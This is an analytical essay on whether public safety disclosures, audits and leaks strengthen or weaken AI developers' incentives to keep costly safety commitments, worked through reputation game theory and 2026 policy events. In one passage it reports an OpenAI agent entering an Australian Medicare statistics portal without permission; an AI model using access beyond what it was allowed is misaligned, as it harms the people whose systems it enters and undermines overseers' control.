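# Whether public safety disclosures strengthen or weaken AI developers' incentives to keep commitments

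## What do AI developers promise and disclose about safety?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety commitments, which are statements about what they will and will not do to keep those systems from causing severe harm. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and many require little of a company when it makes them. They become harder to keep when a finished model proves dangerous by the company's own measure, or when a rival is about to release a better one. Customers, governments and the public then have to judge whether the company will do as it promised, using whatever information the company, its auditors, its critics or its staff have made public.

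### Kinds of safety commitment

Some commitments are pledges to governments. In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to a common set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a policy on severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies have discretion over when that last promise applies, because each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether a model would stay below them.

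The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer looks for, the tests it runs and the safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks give conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight give conditions for halting its development.

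Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold may not be released to users until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced the first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI, Astra needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, provided it has suitable tools and access.

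AI developers write their own safety frameworks, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Developers also revise their frameworks, and a revision can weaken or strengthen a promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4.

Other promises are narrower and concern a test or a release. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing training, or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it judges for itself that it needs more time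 to meet its safety standards.

Keeping promises like these costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also said that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. These are the company's own claims, and an outsider would have trouble checking the one about competitive harm.

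### Kinds of disclosure

Of all their disclosures, developers have the most control over the system card, which they publish with a new model. It describes the tests they ran, what the model could do and which safeguards they added. They write it, decide what goes into it and usually release it on launch day. The Seoul signatories did promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

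In an audit, outsiders examine the developer's models or safeguards. Audits became a formal promise on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US president and six companies. Each company agreed to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, but the text specifies no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

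OpenAI had by then signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at length. They let the auditor write the reports but give OpenAI a say in how much of the evidence readers see. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI will review them before publication and may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

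Evaluators' access matters as much as their right to publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure for reporting safety incidents that OpenAI set out in September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams then review. Employees who are overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving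 other organisations, take longer. OpenAI set these deadlines itself and decides which one applies to each case. The earliest incident in the batch it published that month dated from October 2025.

A developer can lose control of when an incident is disclosed if somebody else knows about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without permission. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, uses the term "incident report" more strictly in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, to mean a formal notification to a government authority,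 which need not reach the public.

Academics and advocacy groups publish scorecards on their own schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. However, scorers can grade only what companies publish, and the paper found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

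Leaks and whistleblower accounts come from people who work at a company or recently left it, and who choose when to speak. In 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said publicly that they were concerned it was retreating from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Such accounts can include information that official documents would leave out. But they are hard to verify, and a dismissed employee may have a grievance, so a careful reader discounts them somewhat.

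Developers disclose some information privately, so officials may know a good deal about a model that customers do not. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. The government kept its framework for reviewing such models confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish it.

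### The audience and what it can withhold

A disclosure matters to a developer because people act on it. Customers, staff, investors, regulators and rivals all make decisions that depend on how far they trust the developer. Customers can switch to another developer, investors can refuse capital or ask for better terms, and staff can leave or speak out.

Regulators can withhold approval or take enforcement action. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

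Rivals that distrust a developer may share less information with it and be less willing to restrain themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says that such sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, recommends conditional promises for safety measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. The company would commit to a measure on the condition that it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will take it too. Rivals that doubt this promise have little reason to match it.

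These groups do not all want the same thing. A regulator may reward a company for delaying a dangerous model, while an investor values the company less because of the lost revenue.

### Hidden conduct and hidden motives

Outsiders often cannot see a developer's conduct, such as whether it ran its tests as described or whether it monitors the models its own employees use. They also cannot see its motives, particularly whether it would keep a promise once doing so went against its interests. Economists call the first problem moral hazard (hidden conduct) and the second adverse selection (hidden characteristics).

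A developer's safety type is its private disposition to keep safety commitments when they conflict with its other interests. The simplest models include only a committed type, which keeps its commitments even then, and an opportunistic type, which keeps them only when it benefits from doing so. Real companies contain factions and replace their leaders, so neither type describes them fully, but the distinction captures what outsiders most want to know.

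Good conduct does not prove that a developer is committed to its promises rather than opportunistic. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, a committed developer would have done so because it had said it would, but an opportunistic one might have done the same because the company was already under pressure over earlier incidents and a bad release could have hurt it more than a delay. The two types behave differently only when a developer would gain from breaking its promise, and an outsider may not be able to tell when that is.

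In these models, a developer's reputation is the probability outsiders assign to its being the committed type, meaning a developer that would keep its promises no matter what. A reputation of 20% means they think there is a one-in-five chance that the developer is this type.

### How an audit changes a reputation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should move such a probability. Suppose that a developer starts with a reputation of 20% and an auditor examines its safeguards. A committed developer gets a clean audit with probability 0.9; it can still fail, because its staff make mistakes and so do auditors. An opportunistic developer gets a clean audit with probability 0.6, since it keeps some safeguards when they pay and the auditor misses some of the gaps. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

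Picture 100 developers in this position, 20 of them committed and 80 opportunistic. On average 18 of the committed ones pass (0.9 × 20), and so do 48 of the opportunistic ones (0.6 × 80). Of the 66 that pass, 18 are committed, so the reputation after a clean audit is

P(committed | clean) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The other 34 developers fail, and only 2 of them are committed:

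P(committed | bad) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.02 / 0.34 ≈ 6%.

The bad result lowers the developer's reputation by 14 points, while the clean one raises it by only 7, because most opportunistic developers also pass. A committed developer is 1.5 times as likely as an opportunistic one to have a clean audit, while an opportunistic developer is four times as likely as a committed one to have a bad audit. If audits are independent, a developer with one bad result needs four clean ones to bring its reputation back above 20%.

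The 0.6 chance that an opportunistic developer passes depends on the quality of the audit. If the auditor cannot talk to staff or read internal messages, more opportunistic developers will pass. If their chance of passing rises to 0.8, a clean audit lifts the developer's reputation only to about 22%. The dispute over access at OpenAI therefore matters to anyone who wants to learn from the reports.

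Small changes in reputation can also matter to the developer. In the first example, a customer who buys only from companies with a reputation of at least 25% would buy after the clean audit but not after the bad one.

The calculation so far takes the developer's behaviour as fixed, but a developer that expects an audit may change what it does. If better safeguards make a clean result more likely, the gap between 27% and 6% is a reason to install them, even for a company that cares only about its sales. But a disclosure may also leave the audience so sure of the developer's type that nothing the developer does next will change their minds, and then an opportunistic company has less to gain from keeping an expensive promise. Disclosure can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep commitments, which leaves the question of when it does each.

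## Why would a self-interested developer keep a costly safety promise?

An opportunistic developer will keep a costly promise if passing for a committed one will earn it more later than the promise costs now. This depends on how long the developer will need its reputation and whether outsiders have any doubt about its motives. Economists developed the argument in the 1970s and 1980s using the example of a chain of shops, and much of it applies to AI developers.

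### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten published the chain-store story in 1978, and Trockel (1986) retells it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, knowing everything that happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor opens one, the chain store can share the market peacefully or start a price war that hurts them both. In Trockel's version, the chain store earns 5 in a town it has to itself, 2 in a town it shares and 0 in a price war.

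The store can earn more by fighting early competitors than by sharing every town. If it fights the first seven and this scares off the next nine, it earns at least 45, whereas sharing all 20 towns earns it 40. Yet Selten showed that rational players who know each other's payoffs would never behave this way, a result he called the chain-store paradox.

An AI developer under pressure to make exceptions is in a similar position. Suppose that in each period a different party may press it to waive a published safeguard. The party might be a ministry that wants to use a model for a forbidden purpose, or a business partner that wants access before safety tests end. The payoffs below use invented numbers.

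| What happens | Party's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The party does not ask | 0 | v = 2 |
| The party asks and the developer yields | k = 1 | 0 |
| The party asks and the developer refuses | −c = −1 | −x = −1 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff one period from now is worth 90% of the same payoff today. The notation comes from *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), which studies a version of the chain-store game with news about the store's motives.

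All of these economists wrote about shops and monopolists, so the waiver case is an application of their game, not one of their results. The game fits requests that a developer would rather not receive. It does not fit a customer who pays so well for an exception that the developer welcomes the request, or a rival's product launch, which a reputation for firmness would not prevent. Under that kind of competitive pressure, a reputation would have to benefit the developer in some other way, such as by attracting customers who prefer a developer they trust.

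### Why the promise collapses when everyone knows the motives

Suppose there are 20 periods and everyone knows the developer is opportunistic. In the last period, refusing a request to break its promise lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and can't influence any later party, so the developer yields. The last party can predict this, so it makes the request.

Refusing in the 19th period would be worthwhile only if it kept the last party from asking. But the last party will ask regardless, so the developer yields in the 19th period too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th period, and so on back to the first. Every party therefore asks and the developer always yields, earning nothing when it could have earned 2 per period.

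Neither publishing the promise nor having a good record changes this argument. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the store had fought every earlier competitor, the next one would still expect it not to fight, because that competitor is so sure of the store's motives that it treats past fights as irrelevant. Selten himself found this conclusion implausible.

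### How a small doubt restores it

Milgrom and Roberts solved the problem by making the competitors slightly unsure whether they had understood the store correctly. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, independently reached much the same answer by assuming a small chance that the store prefers fighting. In the waiver case, the equivalent is a small chance that the developer is the committed type, which refuses every request.

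An opportunistic developer still yields in the last period. A party that assigns probability p to the committed type therefore expects to gain (1 − p)k − pc by asking. This is positive only if p is below k/(k + c), which is 1/2 with these numbers. A developer whose reputation is above 1/2 can therefore avoid a request in the last period.

In the period before that, 100 developers with a reputation of 30% would include 30 committed and 70 opportunistic ones. All 30 committed developers refuse if a party asks. If the 70 opportunistic ones all yielded, a refusal would prove commitment and keep the last party away. That is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the developer, which gives up only 1 by refusing, so an opportunistic developer would do better to refuse. But if all 70 refused, a refusal would prove nothing, the reputation would stay at 30% and the last party would ask anyway.

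The only stable outcome lies in between. Thirty of the 70 opportunistic developers refuse (strictly, each refuses with probability 3/7), so half of the developers that refuse are committed, and refusing raises a developer's reputation to exactly 50%. The last party is then indifferent, and it stays away five times in nine, just often enough to make refusing worthwhile.

In this earlier period, 60 of the 100 developers would refuse a party that asked. The party would lose on average by asking, so it does not ask. It would break even if half of the developers refused, which happens at a reputation of 25%.

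The same calculation applies to every earlier period. A refusal must raise the reputation to the next period's cutoff, so the overall chance of a refusal is the current reputation divided by that cutoff. The party breaks even when this chance is 1/2, so the current cutoff is half the next one. With n periods left, counting the current one, the cutoff is (1/2)ⁿ, or (k/(k + c))ⁿ in general.

| Periods left, counting the current one | Reputation above which no party asks | Chance that an opportunistic developer with a 1% reputation refuses, if a party asks |
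|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 31% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 64% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 100% |

A 1% reputation is therefore enough to deter requests while at least seven periods remain. In a 20-period game, an opportunistic developer that starts with this reputation gets 14 periods without requests, with a present value of about 15.4. It would have earned nothing if everyone had known its motives. The number of remaining periods needed depends on how much the parties gain from a waiver. If a waiver were worth 3 to them instead of 1, the cutoff would fall by only a quarter with each additional period remaining, and a 1% reputation would deter requests only while at least 17 periods remained.

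The developer's patience also matters. Dilmé and Kolb note that refusing is never worthwhile if the loss from refusing, x, is at least δv/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, because that is the most an endless run of quiet periods could be worth. Here the limit is 18, and the developer loses only 1 by refusing. Milgrom and Roberts found that a developer that cares more about the future refuses more readily, which discourages requests and makes the reputation even more valuable.

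While the end is far off, outsiders can learn nothing about the developer's type from even a long record of kept promises, because nobody asks the developer to break a promise and both types would refuse if asked.

A promise can hold even when every party knows the developer is opportunistic, provided they are unsure whether the others know it too, an observation Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom. To keep up appearances, the developer may then refuse to break it, and each party expects this. A public announcement that the developer is opportunistic may therefore undo a promise that could have survived if each party had learned this privately.

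### Why incentives fail near the end

With six periods left, a reputation of 1% no longer deters requests, and a party asks for a waiver. Counting both types of developer, the chance of a refusal is 32%. Refusing raises the developer's reputation to 3.1% and leaves the next party undecided about whether to ask. If the developer yields, everyone learns that it is opportunistic, and every later party gets its waiver. As the table shows, the chance that an opportunistic developer with a 1% reputation refuses roughly halves with each period that passes, and is zero in the last period.

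An opportunistic developer would break a costlier promise sooner. If a refusal cost 5 instead of 1, the developer would need at least four later quiet periods to make up the loss, so it would yield in any of the last four periods whatever its reputation. This is a problem for safety commitments because the promise to hold back a dangerous model may be the costliest one a developer makes.

A developer's incentive to keep a promise depends on how long its reputation stays valuable, and that value can disappear long before the company closes. This could happen if the developer gained a decisive lead, meaning that its systems were so far ahead that customers and governments had to deal with it whether they trusted it or not. Promises about the most dangerous models might well come due at about the same time. The developer could then be most tempted to break its promises just when its reputation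 is worth least to it.

Selling the company may not end a developer's incentive to protect its reputation. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, treats a firm's identity as separate from its owners, so a reputation can belong to the firm's name and outlast any one owner. An owner who plans to sell then has a reason to protect the name, because a buyer will pay for it. That reason disappears if the buyer wants only the models and staff and plans to drop the name.

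A change of control can make the people in charge plan less far ahead, even if the company continues. An executive who expects to lose the job next year gains little from trust in the company five years from now, unless the executive's pay depends on it.

Nobody knows the date of such an end in advance, and without a fixed last period the backward argument cannot start. Milgrom and Roberts show that a store facing an endless series of competitors can deter them all, even if everyone knows its motives. But they also show that rational play is equally consistent with every competitor entering and the store never fighting, and with uncountably many other outcomes. An open-ended future therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that an opportunistic developer will keep its promise.

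The risk of an end also acts like impatience, making the developer discount quiet periods that may never come. If a refusal costs 1, refusing can still be worthwhile unless the chance of an end in any given period is above about 63%. If it costs 10, a chance of about 7% is enough to rule refusing out. A company that thinks it might gain a decisive lead within a few years could already be past that threshold for its most costly promises.

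### Do the assumptions fit AI developers?

The closest real case to the waiver game is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses within three days, and the company refused on 26 February. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

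An appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one in September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government. In a separate case in California, a judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

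Anthropic suffered real losses for refusing, and anyone who might press it next could see that, though either type of developer might have done the same. The case differs from the model because the department could decide how much the refusal would harm Anthropic. The department also deals with many suppliers over many years, so it has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analysed a game in which both sides have reputations to protect, and each may accept losses for some time in the hope that the other gives in first. A reputation for refusing protects a developer less well against an opponent like that than against a series of parties that each ask once.

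The model also assumes that every later party sees every refusal and concession. The Pentagon dispute became public, but a developer and a customer could privately agree to a waiver, and neither would have much reason to announce it. An opportunistic developer has nothing to gain by refusing if it expects a concession to stay secret.

The model also assumes that the developer's type never changes. Suppose instead that management has a 10% chance of being replaced each period, and that 1% of new management teams are committed. A developer that has just yielded would then start the next period with a reputation of 0.1% instead of zero. By the cutoffs above, that is enough to deter requests with ten periods left. The cutoffs would shift if types could change, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a developer loses less by yielding when there is turnover. Turnover also makes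 a good record less informative, because the people who earned it may have left.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that one concession permanently destroys a developer's reputation. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they built their model this way, and write that the power of reputation "seems to be positively related to its fragility". Reputations based on actual safety commitments are less fragile, because developers leave themselves discretion and revise their frameworks, and an outsider may not be able to tell a justified exception from a broken promise. If committed developers also granted one request in ten, for good reasons, a concession would lower a reputation of 50% to about 9% instead of to zero. An opportunistic developer could then yield and keep part of its reputation, so it would have less reason to refuse. A precise promise with few exceptions gives a company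 a stronger incentive to keep it because it is riskier to make.

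## When does information about a developer's motives weaken its incentive?

In the waiver game, the parties learn about a developer's motives only from how it answers requests, but real outsiders have other evidence. Someone may leak the minutes of a meeting where executives discussed how to get out of a promise, or a former employee may testify about how seriously management took the promise. Such evidence can come out whether or not the developer is keeping its promises at the time. Dilmé and Kolb added a steady supply of it to the chain-store game and found that it can remove an opportunistic player's reason to act committed, if the evidence is good enough and the player gives up enough by acting committed.

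Their paper is about a monopolist and its competitors and does not mention AI. The waiver case again only applies it, using the same invented payoffs. The developer gains v = 2 from a quiet period and loses x = 1 from a refusal. The party that asks gains k = 1 from a waiver and loses c = 1 from a refused request. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

### A signal in every period

Each period now has two steps. First, a party decides whether to ask for a waiver, and the developer answers if asked. Then the whole audience sees a signal that depends only on the developer's type, so the developer cannot influence it. The type never changes and each signal is independent of earlier ones, so every period brings new evidence of the same quality.

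The audience therefore updates its belief twice. Suppose the developer has reputation φ and an opportunistic developer refuses with probability q. A refusal raises the reputation to φ / (φ + q(1 − φ)), and a concession reduces it to zero. The signal then multiplies the odds that the developer is committed by the probability that a committed developer would produce that signal, divided by the probability that an opportunistic one would. If nobody asks, only the signal changes the reputation.

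For example, suppose that in any period a former employee describes management as cynical about its promises at 60% of opportunistic developers and, because every company has some unhappy staff, at 40% of committed ones. Such an account multiplies the odds that the developer is committed by 40/60. If the developer's reputation was 20%, its odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 6, and its reputation drops to about 14%.

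Tomek Korbak's claim that OpenAI wanted to back out of its promise on evaluators is close to a signal of this kind, because it concerned the company's intentions and OpenAI had no control over it. But many real disclosures reveal conduct as well as motives. A leak showing that a developer skipped a test depends on what the developer did, so the possibility of such a leak gives the developer a reason to run the test.

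### Why a refusal is worth less

Dilmé and Kolb solve the game backwards, starting with the last period. The signals change nothing in that period, where an opportunistic developer yields and a party asks when the developer's reputation is below k/(k + c), or 50%.

In the period before that, without signals, a refusal has to raise an opportunistic developer's reputation to 50%. With signals, exactly 50% is not enough, because a signal arrives before the last party decides and an opportunistic developer's signals tend to be bad. A quiet last period is worth 1.8 to the developer today, and refusing reduces its payoff by 1. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if the developer has at least a 5/9 chance of having a reputation above 50% after the signal.

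The reputation a developer needs for that chance depends on the quality of the signal. Dilmé and Kolb's example uses a numerical score that follows a bell curve, centred on 1 for the committed type and 0 for the opportunistic type. The noise is the standard deviation of the score. The table applies this example to 100 developers, each with a reputation of 20% and facing a request in the second-to-last period. The 20 committed developers always refuse.

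| Noise | Chance that a committed developer outscores an opportunistic one | Reputation after a refusal | Reputation above which no party asks | Opportunistic developers that refuse, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 50% | 25% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 58% | 29% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 76% | 65% | 33% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 91% | 45% | 2 |

When the noise is 0.5, the signal will probably expose an opportunistic developer before the last party decides, so refusing is rarely worthwhile for that developer. It is worthwhile only if a refusal is almost proof of commitment, which requires nearly all opportunistic developers to yield. Parties can predict this, so they now make requests of developers whose reputations would previously have deterred them from asking.

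The calculation for earlier periods has the same form, but the value of a reputation now depends on all the quiet periods that may follow and the signals that may end them. Dilmé and Kolb show that this gives a single sequence of cutoffs that rise as the end approaches. Each cutoff is k/(k + c) times the reputation that makes an opportunistic developer indifferent between refusing and yielding.

Signals also arrive in periods when nobody asks for anything, so an opportunistic developer can lose reputation without breaking a promise. Suppose it starts with a reputation of 10% and the noise is 1.5. After ten such periods, its reputation will typically be about 1%. Without signals, it would still be 10%.

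A longer horizon therefore has two effects, which Dilmé and Kolb describe as opposing forces in an earlier version of the paper. They write that a longer game strengthens the ordinary incentive to build a reputation but also brings more information, which makes a reputation harder to sustain.

### How costly a refusal can be

Without signals, the early cutoffs fall towards zero as the game gets longer, so in a long enough game even a tiny reputation deters every early request. Dilmé and Kolb call this full deterrence. With signals, the early cutoffs may stop falling at some level above zero. A developer whose reputation starts below that level then gets a request in the first period, however long the game is.

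Which of these happens depends on how much the developer loses by refusing. An opportunistic developer whose reputation is at a very low cutoff doubles that reputation by refusing a request, because half of all developers would refuse at the cutoff. It then has some quiet periods while the signals gradually lower its reputation. Once its reputation is back at the cutoff, the developer has nothing more to gain, because the next party asks and refusing is no better for it than yielding.

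Let τ be the number of periods until the reputation has fallen back to that critical level. The refusal then earns the developer

x̄ = v × E[δ + δ² + … + δ^(τ−1)],

where E is the average over the signals that an opportunistic developer produces. This is the threshold cost. If x is at most x̄, refusing is worthwhile even for a developer with almost no reputation, and a long enough game has full deterrence. If x is higher, it does not.

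In that second case, the cutoff settles at a level where a refusal keeps further requests away for longer. Doubling a reputation from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the corresponding odds, but doubling it from 30% to 60% multiplies them by 3.5, and the signals take longer to reverse the larger increase. Even if a developer starts above the cutoff, the signals eventually lower its reputation below it. As the game gets longer, the share of periods in which an opportunistic developer faces a request approaches 100%.

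Patience strengthens deterrence less when there are signals, because the signals prevent most of the later quiet periods that a patient developer values highly. Without signals, the highest refusal cost at which full deterrence is possible is δv/(1 − δ), which grows without bound as the developer becomes more patient. With signals, the limit for a perfectly patient developer is v(E[τ] − 1), which is finite. Here E[τ] is the average number of periods until the developer's reputation falls to the critical level, which is between 3.1 and 5.9 if the noise is 1.5. With that noise and v = 2, full deterrence is impossible for any developer if a refusal costs more than about 9.8.

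In the waiver case, refusing lowers the developer's payoff by only 1, and the same signals do not prevent full deterrence. A developer that has just doubled a low reputation has about a 76% chance of a quiet next period. That period alone is worth 1.37 to it today, more than the 1 it loses by refusing.

### How much information a promise can survive

The time until a reputation falls to the critical level depends on how quickly the signals give an opportunistic developer away. Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, measures this speed. It is the average amount by which one signal lowers the logarithm of the odds when the developer is in fact opportunistic:

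D = E[log(probability of the signal from an opportunistic developer / probability of the signal from a committed one)].

For example, former employees give accounts of 60% of opportunistic developers and 40% of committed ones. An account lowers the log odds that a developer is committed by log(60/40), or 0.405, and the absence of one raises them by the same amount. For an opportunistic developer, the average fall is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, so D is about 0.081. If both types were equally likely to produce each signal, D would be zero and the audience would learn nothing about the developer's type.

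A refusal that doubles a low reputation raises the log odds by log 2, or about 0.69. In general the figure is −log(k/(c + k)). The average time until the signals undo it is this distance divided by the speed:

E[τ] = (−log(k/(c + k)) + overshoot) / D.

The overshoot is the average distance by which the last bad signal carries the log odds past the critical level. It is hard to calculate but always positive, so ignoring it gives a condition that errs on the safe side. A very patient developer needs v(E[τ] − 1) to be more than x, and Dilmé and Kolb show that this is certain if

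D ≤ (v/(x + v)) × −log(k/(c + k)).

A sufficiently patient developer then has full deterrence in long games.

If the scores follow bell curves with means 1 apart, D is 1 divided by twice the square of the noise. In the waiver case, where v = 2 and x = 1, the condition holds if the noise is at least about 1.04. At that level, a committed developer outscores an opportunistic one about 75% of the time, so outsiders can learn a good deal about motives before that information undoes the incentive. With v = 1 and x = 5, the noise must be at least about 2.08, which lowers that share to 63%. If the loss from a refusal were 20 times the value of a quiet period, the noise would have to be at least about 3.9, which would lower the share to 57%.

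When keeping a promise requires a greater sacrifice, less information about the developer's motives is therefore enough to destroy its incentive to keep it. A developer may keep refusing small favours under a flow of leaks that would destroy its incentive to hold back a finished model. Promises are also more vulnerable when the parties gain more from a waiver. If a waiver were worth 3 to them instead of 1, the noise in the waiver case would have to be at least 1.61, because they would be willing to ask developers with better reputations.

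A signal that fails this test may still leave full deterrence intact, because the test ignores the overshoot. Dilmé and Kolb give a second condition, under which full deterrence must fail. Their example with v = 1, x = 5 and a noise of 1.5 only just meets it, with D at 0.222 and the limit at about 0.219. For noise between roughly 1.5 and 2.08, one would have to calculate the overshoot to know whether full deterrence holds.

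No one has measured D for leaks or testimony about an AI developer, and doing so would be hard. Assuming that every period brings independent evidence probably overstates how fast outsiders learn, since ten articles about the same leaked memo are closer to one signal than to ten.

### When signals do little harm, or help

Dilmé and Kolb's result concerns an endless flow of signals. A single leak does much less damage in a long game. Suppose a developer has a 1% reputation, a leak cuts those odds to a third of what they were, and no further signals follow. Its reputation would then deter requests while at least nine periods remained, instead of seven, based on the cutoffs for the game without signals. But a leak that proved the developer opportunistic would end all deterrence immediately.

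Very noisy signals can even strengthen a developer's position. In Dilmé and Kolb's example, this happens at some reputations when the noise is 30. A signal that carries almost no information still moves the reputation slightly up or down, so it may by chance lift a developer from just below a cutoff to above it. The effect can be larger when refusing reduces the developer's payoff only a little. If a refusal in the waiver case reduced the payoff by 0.5, a developer in the second-to-last period would need only a 28% chance of a quiet last period to make refusing worthwhile. With a noise of 1.5, it has that chance even if a refusal raises its reputation only to 46%, because a good signal may then raise it to 50%. Refusing then becomes worthwhile for more opportunistic developers, and the cutoff falls from 25% to 23%.

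A more informative signal is also not always worse for the incentive. Suppose a damaging memo leaks in each period from 60 out of 100 opportunistic developers and from 20 out of 100 committed ones. A leaked memo then lowers the odds that a developer is committed by two thirds. A developer that had just doubled a low reputation by refusing would fall back below the cutoff and get a request, so only the 40 opportunistic developers without a leaked memo would avoid a request in the next period.

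Now suppose the whole discussion leaks along with the memo and shows that management rejected the memo at 17 of the 20 committed developers and 30 of the 60 opportunistic ones. For those developers, the odds of being committed fall only to 17/30 of what they were, and a doubled reputation stays just above the cutoff. Seventy of the 100 opportunistic developers then have a quiet next period. The audience has strictly more information than before, yet a developer that cares mostly about the near future has more reason to refuse. Dilmé and Kolb use such a case to show that no general ranking of signals by informativeness also ranks them by their effect on deterrence. The two rankings are linked only at the extremes. Sufficiently revealing signals bring back Selten's outcome, in which parties ask whenever the reputation is below 50%, and sufficiently uninformative ones bring back full deterrence.

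The harm also depends on the game having a known last period. Dilmé and Kolb note that if the game never ended, full deterrence would be a possible outcome with any signals, provided that x is less than δv/(1 − δ). Everyone could expect the developer to refuse, and to yield forever if it ever yielded once. These expectations do not depend on doubt about the developer's type, so signals about its type cannot undermine them. But full deterrence is only one of many possible outcomes, as it is in the endless game without signals.

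Dilmé and Kolb do not solve two versions of the game that matter for AI developers. In the first, the committed type occasionally yields, as a developer with a flexible safety framework might. In the second, outsiders have seen evidence that the developer has not, such as a private briefing by a former employee. The developer could then learn something from a request about what outsiders know, which complicates its decision.

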